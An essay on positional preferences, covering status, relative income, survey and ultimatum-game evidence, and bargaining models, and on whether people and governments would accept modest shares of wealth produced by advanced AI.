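A heritable trait becomes more common if its carriers leave more offspring than others do, however many they leave in total. Suppose a population is split evenly between a lineage that triples every generation and one that quadruples. After ten generations, the slower-growing lineage is about 59,000 times its original size, but its share of the population has fallen from 50% to about 5%.

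This alone doesn't explain a concern for rank, since an animal that just tried to have as many offspring as possible would do equally well. Rank itself must also help animals reproduce. In many species, including apes, high-ranking animals get better food and more chances to mate. Females have reason to prefer high-ranking males, who can protect them better and whose sons will probably rank high too if strength is heritable. Once females choose this way, males who strive for rank leave more offspring, and the striving spreads. The taste for sweet food probably arose similarly when food was scarce, and people still have it now that sugar is cheap. The account is plausible, though one could tell a similar story about many other traits.

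A concern for relative success can also be an advantage in dealing with rivals. Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997) identified conditions under which players who care about their relative payoffs end up with higher material payoffs than players who care only about their own. A standard model of two competing firms shows how this can happen. Suppose their product costs nothing to make and sells at a price of 12 minus their total output. If both maximise profit, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If one firm instead maximises its lead over the other, it produces 6 units whatever the rival does. The rival then maximises its own profit by producing 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9. But if both firms try to maximise their lead, both produce 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. A concern for relative success is therefore profitable only against rivals who do not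 share it and who adjust to it.

Abundance would not remove a desire of this kind, because genes change slowly and the desire does not depend on anyone being poor. People might change it deliberately, though. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes an imagined "solved world" in which human labour is obsolete and human nature is malleable. People who suffer from being behind might gladly give up the desire for rank, but those who enjoy being ahead would have less reason to.

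### Veblen and display

People can't buy status directly, since it depends on what others think of them, but they can buy things that others will see. The economist Thorstein Veblen called this conspicuous consumption in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). In his account, landed aristocrats showed their rank by visibly not working, and the rising urban middle classes later showed theirs by spending. €870 Prada trainers serve the same purpose today, since a much cheaper pair would be just as good to walk in.

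Such a display works only while most people can't afford it or would rather spend the money on something else. If everyone becomes richer, more people buy the trainers, and people who want to stand out have to buy something more expensive. Veblen concluded that no increase in a society's wealth could satisfy this motive, which he described as "the desire of every one to excel every one else".

Veblen's conclusion follows for people who want to be better off than others. People who only want to keep up, like Adam Smith's labourer with his linen shirt, are easier to satisfy. But Veblen also thought that the spending expected at each rank rises as society gets richer.

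### Goods in fixed supply

Some people care about relative wealth because it determines who gets things in fixed supply. Suppose a town has 100 coastal houses, and 101 families, including yours, want one. Each family will bid up to half its wealth, and the 100 highest bidders each get a house at the price of the highest losing bid. Your family has $2 million and the others have $1 million each, so you can bid $1 million and they can bid only $500,000. You get a house for $500,000, and one of the other families goes without.

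Then AI increases your wealth a thousandfold, to $2 billion, and theirs ten-thousandfold, to $10 billion each. You can now bid $1 billion for a house, but each of them can bid $5 billion. They buy all 100 houses at $1 billion each, and you have none, although you can buy a thousand times as much of everything else. If everyone's wealth had grown a thousandfold, you would still have outbid them.

Like the art lover bidding for a painting, you would be satisfied if you already owned the house or had a right to buy it at the old price, however rich your neighbours became. Postlewaite makes the related point that where everything has a price, other people's wealth matters to buyers only through its effect on prices.

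How much the loss matters depends on what else you can buy. Advanced technology might provide artificial coastlines or very good virtual ones, which may satisfy a family that wants sea air and a view but will not satisfy one that wants this particular bay. Abundance therefore removes this motive only where people accept substitutes. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, an article about Bostrom's book, points out that land would still be limited after an economic explosion. Room for building would be finite even if people settled space, and if they didn't, housing could absorb much of the new wealth, as it already does in rich countries.

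### Partners, allies and deference

Many other things that people want are not for sale. *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 1991) mentions attractive partners, good seats in church, a respectful audience when they speak and the cemetery plot with the best view. Societies often give these to people of high rank. High rank may also bring allies, since people who have it may find it easier to cooperate with one another.

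Their model concerns partners. Nobody in it cares about rank for its own sake. Couples share what each person brings, so everybody prefers a partner who brings more, but nobody can buy one. The richest man ends up with the woman who brings the most, the second richest with the next, and so on. A man's partner therefore depends on how many men are richer than he is. His parents know this, so they save more for him than they otherwise would. (Only sons inherit in the model, which keeps the mathematics simple.)

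Suppose all parents have 100 units to divide between themselves and a son. Both generations have logarithmic utility, and a partner adds between 0 and 1 to the family's utility, from the least desirable to the most. If a lottery assigned partners, all parents would keep 50 units and leave 50. If wealth decides, this arrangement breaks down, because any parents could move their son to the top by leaving slightly more. Bequests spread out until nobody can gain by changing theirs. As all the parents started out alike, they must then all be equally well off. If b is the bequest and F the fraction of sons who inherit less, this gives

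ln(100 − b) + ln b + F = 2 ln 50.

The parents of the lowest-ranked son leave 50 units, those in the middle leave about 81, and those at the top leave about 90. Every family ends up with the utility it would have had with the least desirable partner and no competition, because the others give up exactly as much utility as they gain from a better partner. Under the lottery, the average family's utility would be 0.5 higher.

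Growth doesn't help these families. If they all had 100,000 units instead of 100, they would still leave between 50% and 90% of it. Growth would make the contest more extreme if their ordinary wants were satiable. With the satiable utility function 1 − 1/r, the parents of the top son keep only about 1 unit, whether they start with 100 or 10,000. More consumption is worth so little to them that they will give up nearly all of it for a better partner. This is a problem for the argument for modest shares, because the people whose ordinary wants are most easily satisfied may also spend the largest part of a fortune on competing for rank.

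*Incorporating Concern for Relative Wealth into Economic Models* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 1995) showed that, in a version of the model where women decide how hard to work, relative wealth stops mattering when all potential partners bring the same amount to a match. Abundance could have much the same effect if partners bring mainly money, because a rich partner adds little for someone who already has plenty, but it would not if they bring charm or good looks.

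In the 1995 model, the pressure to compete comes from people working harder to avoid being overtaken by those just below them. Removing the richer half of both sexes would thus leave the behaviour of the poorer half unchanged. A few immensely rich people therefore need not make everyone else compete harder, as long as they don't take the partners and honours that others would have had.

People have a reason to display their wealth if others can't observe it. The 1995 paper models display as destroying part of one's wealth in public, which the rich can afford more easily. In its example, the richest woman destroys 43% of her wealth when she has 2.7 times as much as the poorest, but only 25% when she has 20 times as much, because people are further apart in wealth and harder to overtake. More equal shares could therefore lead to more wasteful competition, although Postlewaite cites a different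 model in which greater inequality can increase spending on rank. People with old money have less need to display it than people with new money, because others already know about it.

Wealth doesn't have to determine rank. In what Cole and colleagues call an aristocratic arrangement, sons inherit their rank, and the highest-ranked men marry the wealthiest women even if other men are richer. If a woman breaks the rule by choosing a richer man of lower rank, her son gets the lowest rank and a worse match. Her concern for him can be enough to keep the rule in force, and parents then have no reason to save to improve their sons' rank. People with the same deep preferences would therefore care about relative wealth in a society where it determines rank, but hardly at all in an aristocratic one. Postlewaite suggests that education, social skills and athletic ability also count for more in some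 circles than in others. A society with abundant goods could let some of these replace wealth, but it would still have to decide who gets things that remain scarce, such as the best seats.

### Comparison as information

Other people's results can help a person judge their own. A farmer who harvests 50 sacks of grain cannot tell from that number alone whether he farmed well. If his neighbours harvested 80 on similar land, the weather was probably good and he could learn something from them. If they harvested 30, he probably did well in a bad year. An employee who discovers her colleagues earn more for the same work learns she could ask for more. The economist Larry Samuelson has used this kind of reasoning to explain why evolution might have made people sensitive to what others consume.

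The farmer wants a good harvest, so he has no reason to want his neighbours to do badly. If a reliable adviser could tell him how much his land should yield, he would not need to compare his harvest with theirs. Abundance could remove most of the practical need for comparison, because information would improve and less would depend on a single harvest or salary. During a rapid transition, however, people's own past would be a poor guide to what they could expect, and they might compare themselves with others more than before. If evolution turned the useful habit of comparison into a feeling, that feeling could also outlast its usefulness, as the taste for sugar has.

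### Wealth that becomes power

A large gap in wealth can give one person power over another. The richer person can buy what the other depends on, or pay to influence courts, officials and the media. The poorer person then finds it harder to refuse what the richer one proposes, even if both are rich by historical standards.

Suppose you own a coastal house, a developer wants to build in front of it, and each side's chance of winning the dispute equals its share of the total spending on lawyers and campaigning. If you can spend $1 million and she can spend $2 million, your chance is one in three. If your budget then grows a thousandfold and hers ten-thousandfold, you have $1 billion against her $20 billion, and your chance falls to one in 21. Even if you have no wish to be richer than she is, you have a good reason to worry about the ratio between your budgets. States that compare their armies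 for security do so for a similar reason.

Abundance would stop others from using the threat of hunger to force a person with a secure income into an agreement, but it would not protect that person from a richer opponent who controlled the courts or the police. Rights that money cannot override could satisfy people who only want to be safe, even without equal wealth, but not people who want to control others, because satisfying them would require other people to give up control of their own lives.

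### Status in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what would give life meaning if technology could do everything useful. He is fairly optimistic about scarcity, and told Big Think that generosity generally becomes easier for people who are doing well. According to The Economist, he also regards some competition as a failure of coordination, since everyone would have time for better things if they all agreed to stop. This describes the parents in the partner model very well, but they all began with the same wealth, so a lottery threatened none of them. A family that expected to win would have less reason to agree.

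The Economist adds that some competition, such as sport, is worth keeping for its own sake. It expects people to keep enjoying beating each other even after machines can beat them all. Interest in chess has grown since 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But wealth could spoil even this kind of contest. *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines athletes with robot bodies, where the richest player buys the best body and always wins. It raises the possibility of special zones where everyone competes in a randomly assigned biological body, which would stop wealth from deciding the result.

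Bostrom describes a "plastic" world, which people can reshape almost at will. He acknowledges that positional goods and control over others are exceptions, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks he underestimates them. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that in many circumstances these exceptions are enough to keep the world far from solved. He also doubts that abundance would last. If some beings reproduce faster than others and pass on the traits that help them do so, their descendants will spread until they run into limits, and even beings with no interest in reproducing will have to compete with them for resources.

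The arithmetic supports him. A population that grows by 1% a year would use up a ten-thousandfold increase in resources in about 930 years, and one that doubles every year would do so in a little over 13. But his argument is mainly about absolute scarcity. Resources per head could become scarce again, which would be a problem even for people who didn't care about rank. The argument also depends on nobody being able to limit reproduction. Schwitzgebel guesses that a future without reproductive competition would be unstable, because a single lineage that grew exponentially would restart the competition. He doesn't think the competition would necessarily be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation.

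### If every product were free

*A world without work?*, a paper by an economist and a philosopher in the journal *Economics and Philosophy*, describes a hypothetical machine that makes any product at no cost. At first only some people have one. Goods that the machine can make become cheap, while those that still need human labour become relatively expensive. Eventually everyone has a machine, and the price of everything it makes falls to zero.

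Expensive trainers would then be useless for showing status, because anybody could have a perfect copy. If people still wanted status, they would look for something that remained scarce, and the paper suggests this would be human time. Everyone has only 24 hours a day, so a chair that took a carpenter two weeks to make could still set its owner apart. Demand for handmade goods and personal services would give people work. Because machine-made goods would be free, customers would have to give their own time in exchange, probably through money, since the carpenter might not want whatever a particular customer could do. Some inequality would remain, because people would value some workers' time more than others'.

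According to the paper, people already pay extra for handmade furniture and clothes, and some shirtmakers sell embroidered initials to make machine-made shirts look handmade. But if machines can imitate the marks of human work, buyers will need proof of who made a thing, or will turn to services that a person performs in front of them. The argument would fail, according to the paper, if machines could copy human beings, since time would no longer be scarce. The digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe are cheap to copy, so the argument would depend heavily on whether people regarded an hour of a digital mind's attention as equal to an hour of a human's.

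The result also depends on everybody having a machine. If a few people owned all the machines and charged for their use, they could trade machine-made goods for other people's time and take the lead in display as well. The paper leaves the distribution of wealth along the way to future research, so the thought experiment shows that people could still pursue status when goods are free, but not who would win. The paper describes competition through consumption as better than many other ways of establishing rank, and certainly better than open conflict.

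| Mechanism | What the person wants | Would abundance remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Status as an end in itself | To be level with others or above them | No, unless people change the desire itself |
| Goods in fixed supply | A particular house, painting or place | Only where substitutes are good enough |
| Rank that brings unpriced goods | Partners, allies, respect | Only if the prizes become equally good |
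| Comparison as information | To know how well one is doing | Mostly, though the feeling may persist |
| Wealth that becomes power | Safety from others, or control over them | No, but secure rights could provide safety |

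## How strong the concern is in surveys, experiments and income data

People may have good reasons to compare themselves with others without caring much about the result. To find out how much they care, economists and psychologists have asked people to choose between imaginary societies, compared the happiness of people with richer and poorer neighbours, and watched people turn down real money because somebody else would get more.

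A simple formula helps in comparing results from such different methods. Let x be a person's income and y the income of the people they compare themselves with, and suppose their utility is

ln x − a·ln y.

The positional weight, a, runs from 0 to 1. If a is 0, only the person's own income matters. If a is 1, only the ratio of x to y matters, and doubling everybody's income changes nothing. For values in between, doubling everybody's income is worth 1 − a times as much to a person as doubling their own income alone.

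### Choosing between imaginary societies

In the best-known survey, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 students, staff and faculty at the Harvard School of Public Health which of two societies they would prefer. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices would be the same in both. About half chose the first society, giving up half their income to be ahead of others. In the formula, this choice requires a positional weight above one third, because the person's own income is half as high in the first society but other people's is one eighth as high.

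How much respondents cared about position depended on the good. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes Solnick and Hemenway's finding that physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time was the least. In a second survey, published in 2005, health and safety were among the least positional. This pattern makes sense if people care most about position where they compete. Good looks help attract a partner mainly when they are better than other people's, but a month's holiday is restful regardless of how much holiday other people get. The 2005 survey also found that respondents' income had no significant effect on how positional they were, although a survey of this kind reaches few very rich people.

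Later studies in other countries found similar differences between goods. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) found that in a random sample of Swedes, income and cars were highly positional, while leisure and car safety were not. In Costa Rica, Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005) found that students cared more about relative standing for cars and houses than for holidays and insurance, but cared about it to some extent for all four. By contrast, Akay, Martinsson and Medhin (2012) found that farmers in northern Ethiopia had, on average, hardly any positional concern about income. This might mean that people compare themselves with others more once their basic needs are met, though one group of farmers is not enough to establish that. If they do, growth could make modest shares of the wealth from AI harder to accept.

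These choices had no consequences for the respondents, so they may have said what sounded right or interesting. Someone who picks the $50,000 society may want to be above others, or may only want to avoid the alternative, which would place them far below everybody else. They may also doubt that prices would stay the same for houses by the sea. A later survey by Solnick, described by the University of Vermont, suggests that Americans want to be only slightly ahead of their neighbours, though two neighbours can't both be ahead of each other.

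### Neighbours, colleagues and tax records

Erzo Luttmer (2005) used people's reported happiness instead of imaginary choices. He combined a survey that interviewed roughly 10,000 Americans twice, several years apart, with data on average earnings in each person's local area. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same loss of happiness as an equal fall in the person's own income, which puts the positional weight close to 1. The association was stronger for people who spent more time with their neighbours.

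That estimate is probably too high. People report their own income with errors, which makes it look less important than it is relative to their neighbours' income. Each "neighbourhood" also had at least 100,000 residents, so most of the neighbours were strangers. People also choose where to live, although Luttmer checked this and concluded that it did not explain the result.

David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez (2012) ran an experiment after a newspaper put the salaries of California's public employees online. They told a random selection of staff at the University of California about the website, then surveyed all the staff a few days later. Among people paid less than the median for their department and type of job, those told about the website were less satisfied with their pay and their job, and more of them intended to look for another job. There was no measurable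 effect on people paid more than the median. If this is typical, wanting to keep up with others is more common than wanting to be ahead of them, which should help agreements to share the wealth from AI.

However, only about a fifth of the staff replied, and the survey recorded intentions a few days after the news. Some staff may have treated their colleagues' pay simply as information about what they could earn elsewhere.

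Norway's tax records had long been public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online, and many Norwegians looked up people they knew. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020) found that the difference in happiness between richer and poorer people grew by 29% after the change, and the difference in life satisfaction by 21%. The website did not change anyone's income, so these increases came from people knowing more about each other's incomes. People may have compared themselves with others, or been treated differently once their income was known. Relative income matters in both cases, but a person who suffers from other people's contempt might be content with a lower rank if nobody could see it.

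Christopher Boyce, Gordon Brown and Simon Moore (2010) used seven years of data on more than 10,000 British adults and found that a person's income rank among people of similar age, education or region predicted life satisfaction. After accounting for rank, they found that neither absolute income nor the group's average income made any further difference. Card and colleagues also found that rank in pay mattered more than the size of the pay gap. But rank and income rise together within one country, so separating their effects depends heavily on statistical assumptions, and Boyce and colleagues had to guess whom people compared themselves with.

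People seem to compare themselves with a fairly narrow group. In *Money and Success*, a survey on siblings and birth order, people cared most about their position relative to friends, then parents, then siblings. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) reported that professional athletes who earned less than the average played worse as the gap widened, and that the effect was larger for better-integrated players. A very rich stranger may therefore bother people less than a slightly richer friend does. This would make modest shares of AI wealth easier to accept, as long as the owners of AI companies remain strangers to everyone else.

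### Paying to make others poorer

Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald (2001) tested whether people would pay to destroy other people's money. Participants in groups of four gambled for cash, and the experimenters gave some of them an arbitrary advantage. Each participant could then anonymously destroy part of the others' winnings, paying 2 to 25 pence for every pound destroyed. About 62% did so, destroying half of all the participants' earnings, and the richest participants lost the most.

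This result is striking, but the sums were small and the winners had done nothing to earn them. Destroying money was also the only thing left to do in the session, so participants may have assumed the experimenters expected it. Many of them considered whether the others deserved their money, which someone who cared only about rank would ignore.

Similar doubts apply to estimates of how common spite is. A model that David Levine fitted to experimental results in 1998 implied that one person in five would give up more than 95 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar. A later model, in which people become less generous towards those who seem selfish to them, explained much of the same behaviour without assuming that most people enjoy seeing others suffer. The difference matters for agreements because a generous offer can calm someone who is angry at selfishness, but not someone who wants others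 to be poor.

### Refusing a small share of a large sum

The ultimatum game is the closest laboratory test of the argument for modest shares. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

*More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers usually offer 40–50%, which responders nearly always accept, and that acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20%. The standard game is played for about $10, so these results don't show that people would refuse a small share of a much larger sum. As Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) point out in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, many people might refuse 1% of $10, which is ten cents, but fewer would probably refuse 1% of $10 million, which is $100,000.

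Theories disagree about how the size of the stake should affect refusals. Fehr and Schmidt's function, with fixed weights, implies that it makes no difference. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 theory, the satisfaction of responding to unfairness has an upper limit but the value of money has none, so refusals should disappear once the stake is large enough. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, suggest letting the weights in Fehr and Schmidt's function vary with the stake.

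Early tests raised the stake from $10 to $100 and found little difference. To test higher stakes on a limited budget, researchers went to countries with lower incomes. Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth (1998) ran games in Slovakia with stakes of up to 62.5 hours' wages. Participants played ten rounds, each with a different partner. Inexperienced players behaved the same at every stake, but over all ten rounds responders refused 17.1% of offers at the lowest stake and 8.8% at the highest.

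*Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (Cameron 1999) tested whether larger stakes change behaviour among students in Yogyakarta, Indonesia. Each student played one round for 5,000 rupiah, about $2.50, and a second for 5,000, 40,000 or 200,000. The largest sum was about three times a typical participant's monthly spending. Proposers offered similar percentages at every stake, averaging between 40% and 45% in the second round. Responders accepted 69% of second-round offers at 5,000 rupiah, 91% at 40,000 and 90% at 200,000.

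Some of this increase could have come from better offers. When Cameron compared offers of the same percentage of the stake, responders were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept when the stake was 200,000 rupiah than when it was 5,000 in the second round. The evidence for that difference was fairly weak, and a test of all three stakes together found no significant difference. One student refused 41,000 rupiah, about a fifth of the largest stake, although that was roughly what he spent in a month.

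The main problem with these experiments is that few proposers made low offers, so the results provide very little evidence about who would accept a small fraction. At 40,000 rupiah, nobody in Yogyakarta offered less than 20%, and at 200,000 only three of 37 did. In an American experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, average offers were above 40% at both $10 and $100, and responders refused just one offer in 39 games.

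Andersen and colleagues solved this problem in eight villages in northeast India, where 458 participants each played once. The instructions explained to proposers why a responder who cared only about money would accept almost anything. Given this explanation, a fifth of proposers offered less than 10%, and 88% offered less than 30%. The stakes were 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, the last of which was worth about 1,600 hours of work, or close to a year's income. In the treatment without added wealth, responders refused 46% of offers at 20 rupees, 36% at 200, 20% at 2,000 and none at 20,000. Refusals became less common as the stake rose even though the average percentage offered fell.

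| Experiment | Highest stake | Refused at lowest stake | Refused at highest stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slonim and Roth, Slovakia | 62.5 hours' pay | 17% | 9% |
| Cameron, Indonesia (second round) | three months' spending | 31% | 10% |
| Andersen and colleagues, India | 1,600 hours' pay | 46% | 0% |

Refusals fell in all three countries, and fell furthest where the stake rose the most. Oosterbeek and colleagues (2004) also found fewer refusals at higher stakes in an analysis of 75 ultimatum experiments, and Fu and colleagues (2007) found the same among about 800 randomly chosen Taiwanese adults. The result is therefore not limited to students or poor villages. This is the best available evidence for the argument for modest shares, because people who would refuse a small fraction of a small sum mostly accept the same fraction when it is worth a lot to them.

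It is less clear how close refusals get to zero. In the Indian experiment, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)*, one of 24 responders refused at the highest stake, according to a blog outline whose count apparently includes all treatments. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 21%. At 2,000 rupees, about a month's income, responders still refused more than a quarter of the offers. Such a minority could block an agreement that needs every party's consent, but not one that needs only a majority.

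The fractions offered were also much larger than some that writers on AI consider. Ten percent of the largest stake was worth 160 hours' pay, or about a month's work. Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01% of that stake would have been worth 2 rupees, or about ten minutes' work, and villagers might well have refused it.

The experiments raised the stake but left the responders as poor as before. The economist Richard Thaler predicted in 1988 that the smallest offer people accept would be proportional to their wealth, because richer people can more easily afford to turn down an insulting offer. If he is right and a villager becomes a thousand times richer, a tenth of 20,000 rupees would be worth ten minutes of her new income, the same as a tenth of 20 rupees was worth to her before. Nearly half the responders refused at the 20-rupee stake. A party might therefore accept a modest share while it is poor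 and resent the same share once it is rich, even if it never wants to go back to being poor.

Answers about imaginary stakes show a slower decline. Straub and Murnighan (1995) asked people for the smallest share they would accept, and the average was 20% for stakes of $10 to $100, 16.6% for $1,000 and 10.5% for $1 million. If the minimum share kept falling by a little over a third with each thousandfold increase, the average person would accept 1% only when the stake exceeded ten million times the world's annual output. This projection is unrealistic because people lose nothing by refusing imaginary money. In Cameron's 200,000-rupiah round, responders accepted only 55% of offers when the money was imaginary, compared with 90% when it was real.

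Straub and Murnighan also found that people compare less when they don't know the total. Of 45 people, 11 would accept a single cent when they knew how much the proposer had to divide, and 29 would when they didn't. The cent was worth the same either way, so the difference must come from comparison or from a belief about what was fair. Payments from AI wealth may likewise cause less resentment while nobody knows how much the owners keep, but people tend to find out eventually, as they did in Norway.

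Refusals don't always show a positional preference, since a responder may reject an offer of 20% because it is unfair. Experiments that vary how people get their roles help separate the two motives. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles, participants paid about twice as much to be the proposer, and the responder's share settled near a third. Equal splits almost vanished, according to Güth and Kocher. If people cared only about the gap between the two payoffs, how the proposer got the role would not matter. An AI company that the public sees as having earned its fortune may therefore be able to keep more of it without opposition than one that seems merely lucky. Karagözoğlu and Urhan add that people who helped produce the money defend their claims to it more strongly, so a public that believes it contributed to AI may hold out for more.

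The behaviour of proposers matters too, because whoever controls the wealth from AI will probably make the offers. As stakes rose, the percentage that proposers offered fell in India, stayed about the same in Indonesia, and moved towards an even split in an experiment in France and Romania by Munier and Zaharia (2003). Unlike responders, proposers face the risk that a lower offer will be rejected and leave them with nothing, and people often become more careful as the sums grow. Different instructions may explain some of the disagreement between these results. Rotella, Larney and Barclay, in *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*, also point out that many earlier studies had too few participants to detect an effect of the stake.

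Bargaining among professionals over large sums also often fails. Goldreich and Pomorski (2011) studied 1,246 online poker tournaments in which the last nine or fewer players could agree to divide the prize money instead of playing on. The average prize pool was about $80,000. Somebody proposed a deal in 65% of the tournaments, but players reached one in only 31%. The size of the pool made no significant difference below $100,000 and only a small one over the whole range. The choice resembles the one in Forethought's example, where two powers can share the future or gamble on winning it. But poker players like gambling more than most people do and may disagree about their chances, so many of these failures probably had nothing to do with status.

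### Whether growth makes people happier

The ultimatum game can show what people will accept but not whether they will be happy with it afterwards. The best evidence on that comes from countries that have already become much richer. If people cared only about their income relative to their compatriots, growth that raised all incomes equally would leave them no happier. Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox.

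Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) challenged it with surveys from many more countries, including a Gallup poll of over 130. People in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and the relationship did not flatten among the richest. A given percentage difference in income went with about the same difference in satisfaction between countries as between people in the same country. In the formula, if people compare themselves with the national average, the effect of income is 1 within a country and 1 − a between countries, where a is the positional weight. Equal effects therefore suggest that a is near 0, whereas Luttmer's results suggest that it is near 1.

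Comparisons between countries make absolute income look more important than it is, because rich countries also tend to have better hospitals, less corruption and less violence, which make people more satisfied regardless of their own purchasing power. Comparisons over time avoid some of this problem, but they are more disputed. Stevenson and Wolfers found that satisfaction had risen with income in several European countries and, after adjusting for changes in the wording of the Japanese survey, in Japan. They agreed that Americans had not become happier. Easterlin and colleagues replied in 2010 that happiness and income move together in booms and recessions, but not over periods of ten years or more.

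Survey answers are also hard to interpret. A person who rates her life as seven out of ten may be comparing it with the best life she can imagine, which may improve as her country gets richer. She could then be much better off than her grandmother and still give the same answer. But people might also compare themselves with foreigners they see on television, in which case differences between countries would partly reflect relative income too. Together, the surveys, the experiments at the University of California and the change in Norway suggest that both absolute and relative income matter, but they don't show how much each would matter in a much richer world.

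A second dispute is about whether individuals stop getting happier above a certain income. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' day-to-day happiness levelled off at an income of around $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had asked people at random moments how they felt, found no such limit. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data on 33,391 employed American adults, with Barbara Mellers as mediator (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers 2023). For most people in the sample, happiness continued to rise with the logarithm of income. It stopped rising, at about $100,000, only among the unhappiest fifth or so, perhaps because more money can't cure grief or depression.

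This is evidence against full satiation, at least at ordinary incomes. But it is weak evidence about whether people care about absolute or relative income, because an American whose income rises can buy more and also outranks more people. The data could look the same even if all the benefit of a high salary came from rank.

### Fortunes and people outside the data

None of these studies shows how somebody with a thousand times today's income would feel about a neighbour with a million times as much. The largest real stake in the ultimatum games was about a year's income, and the surveys of happiness include few people who earn more than half a million dollars a year. A logarithm that fits incomes between $20,000 and $500,000 may fail at $50 million, and the positional weight may also change. It would rise if people satisfied their ordinary wants first, as in the model of parents who spend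 nearly everything on getting their son a better partner, but it would fall if rich people came to care mainly about less positional things, such as health, safety and free time.

The participants also faced a single offer from an anonymous stranger, whereas parties to a distribution agreement would live with the result for decades and see what the others did with their shares. The parties could also organise, refuse together and demand a better offer, which no responder in these games could do.

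Founders of AI companies and heads of government probably differ from most people in ways that matter, because they reached their positions by winning contests, and people who badly want to win are more likely to enter such contests and stay in them. Suppose that 5% of people care intensely about being ahead of others, and that this makes them ten times as likely to reach the top. They would then be about 34% of the people there. With these invented numbers, a survey could correctly find that few people want superiority even though a large share of those negotiating over AI do. Successful people may instead feel less need to prove themselves, and surveys of university staff can't settle which is true.

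The loss from refusing also falls on different people. A villager who turned down 2,000 of 20,000 rupees lost a month's income herself, but if a ruler turned down a treaty because it left the country behind its rival, most of the loss would fall on the citizens, and the ruler might remain one of the richest people in the country.

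## How positional preferences change what each side will accept

A government that compares its country with a rival may turn down a treaty that would make the country richer. The decision depends on how much weight the government gives to the comparison and on what it expects to happen without the treaty. Political scientists developed a simple model of the second factor to explain wars.

### The bargaining range

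Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from a puzzle. Wars are costly, so two governments that foresee how a war would end could agree on that result in advance and save themselves the cost. He describes a dispute in which A can end up with any share of the stakes from 0 to 1. If the two sides fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs A and B the amounts c_A and c_B, measured in utility. If both sides value a share in proportion to its size, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both therefore prefer any agreement that gives A a share between

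p − c_A and p + c_B.

In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the $100. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range, which is $40 wide, the sum of the two costs of fighting.

The result assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, that the two sides can divide the stakes finely, and that neither side likes gambling. A risk-averse side prefers half of the stakes for certain to an even chance of all or nothing. If both sides are risk-averse, the range exists even when fighting uses up or destroys nothing, which is why the two powers in Forethought's coin-flip example gain so much by sharing.

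Positional preferences affect how a party judges a change in total wealth and how willing it is to gamble, but not how it ranks the possible divisions of a fixed total.

### Growth that favours the rival

The formula that helped to compare surveys with each other also works for bargaining. A party with holdings x, whose rival holds y, has the utility

U = ln x − a·ln y,

where a is the positional weight. This form is an illustrative assumption. Nobody has shown that people or governments weigh fortunes in this way, least of all fortunes thousands of times larger than today's. It does have a precedent, because Clark, Frijters and Shields (2008), in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, give a standard equation of happiness research in which one term is the logarithm of a person's income and another is the logarithm of its ratio to a reference income. Combining the two terms gives the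 formula above, with a equal to the ratio term's part of the total weight. If the weights are 3 and 1, for example, a is one quarter. Values strictly between 0 and 1 also fit what people tell researchers. Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Alpizar (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, an early version of the survey of Costa Rican students, found that absolute consumption mattered even for cars and housing.

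Suppose that an agreement multiplies a party's holdings by g and its rival's by h, and that without it both keep what they have. The party accepts if

ln(gx) − a·ln(hy) ≥ ln x − a·ln y.

The starting amounts cancel, which leaves ln g ≥ a·ln h, or

g ≥ hᵃ.

If the rival's holdings grow a millionfold, a party with a positional weight of 0 accepts an agreement as long as it loses nothing. A party with a weight of 0.5 needs its own holdings to grow a thousandfold, one with a weight of 0.9 needs them to grow about 250,000-fold, and one with a weight of 1 needs them to grow a millionfold.

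The next table shows the smallest share of the later total that one party would accept under this rule if both parties start with 1 unit.

| Positional weight | Total of 10,000 | Total of 1 million | Total of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | one part in 10¹² |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.9 | 29% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

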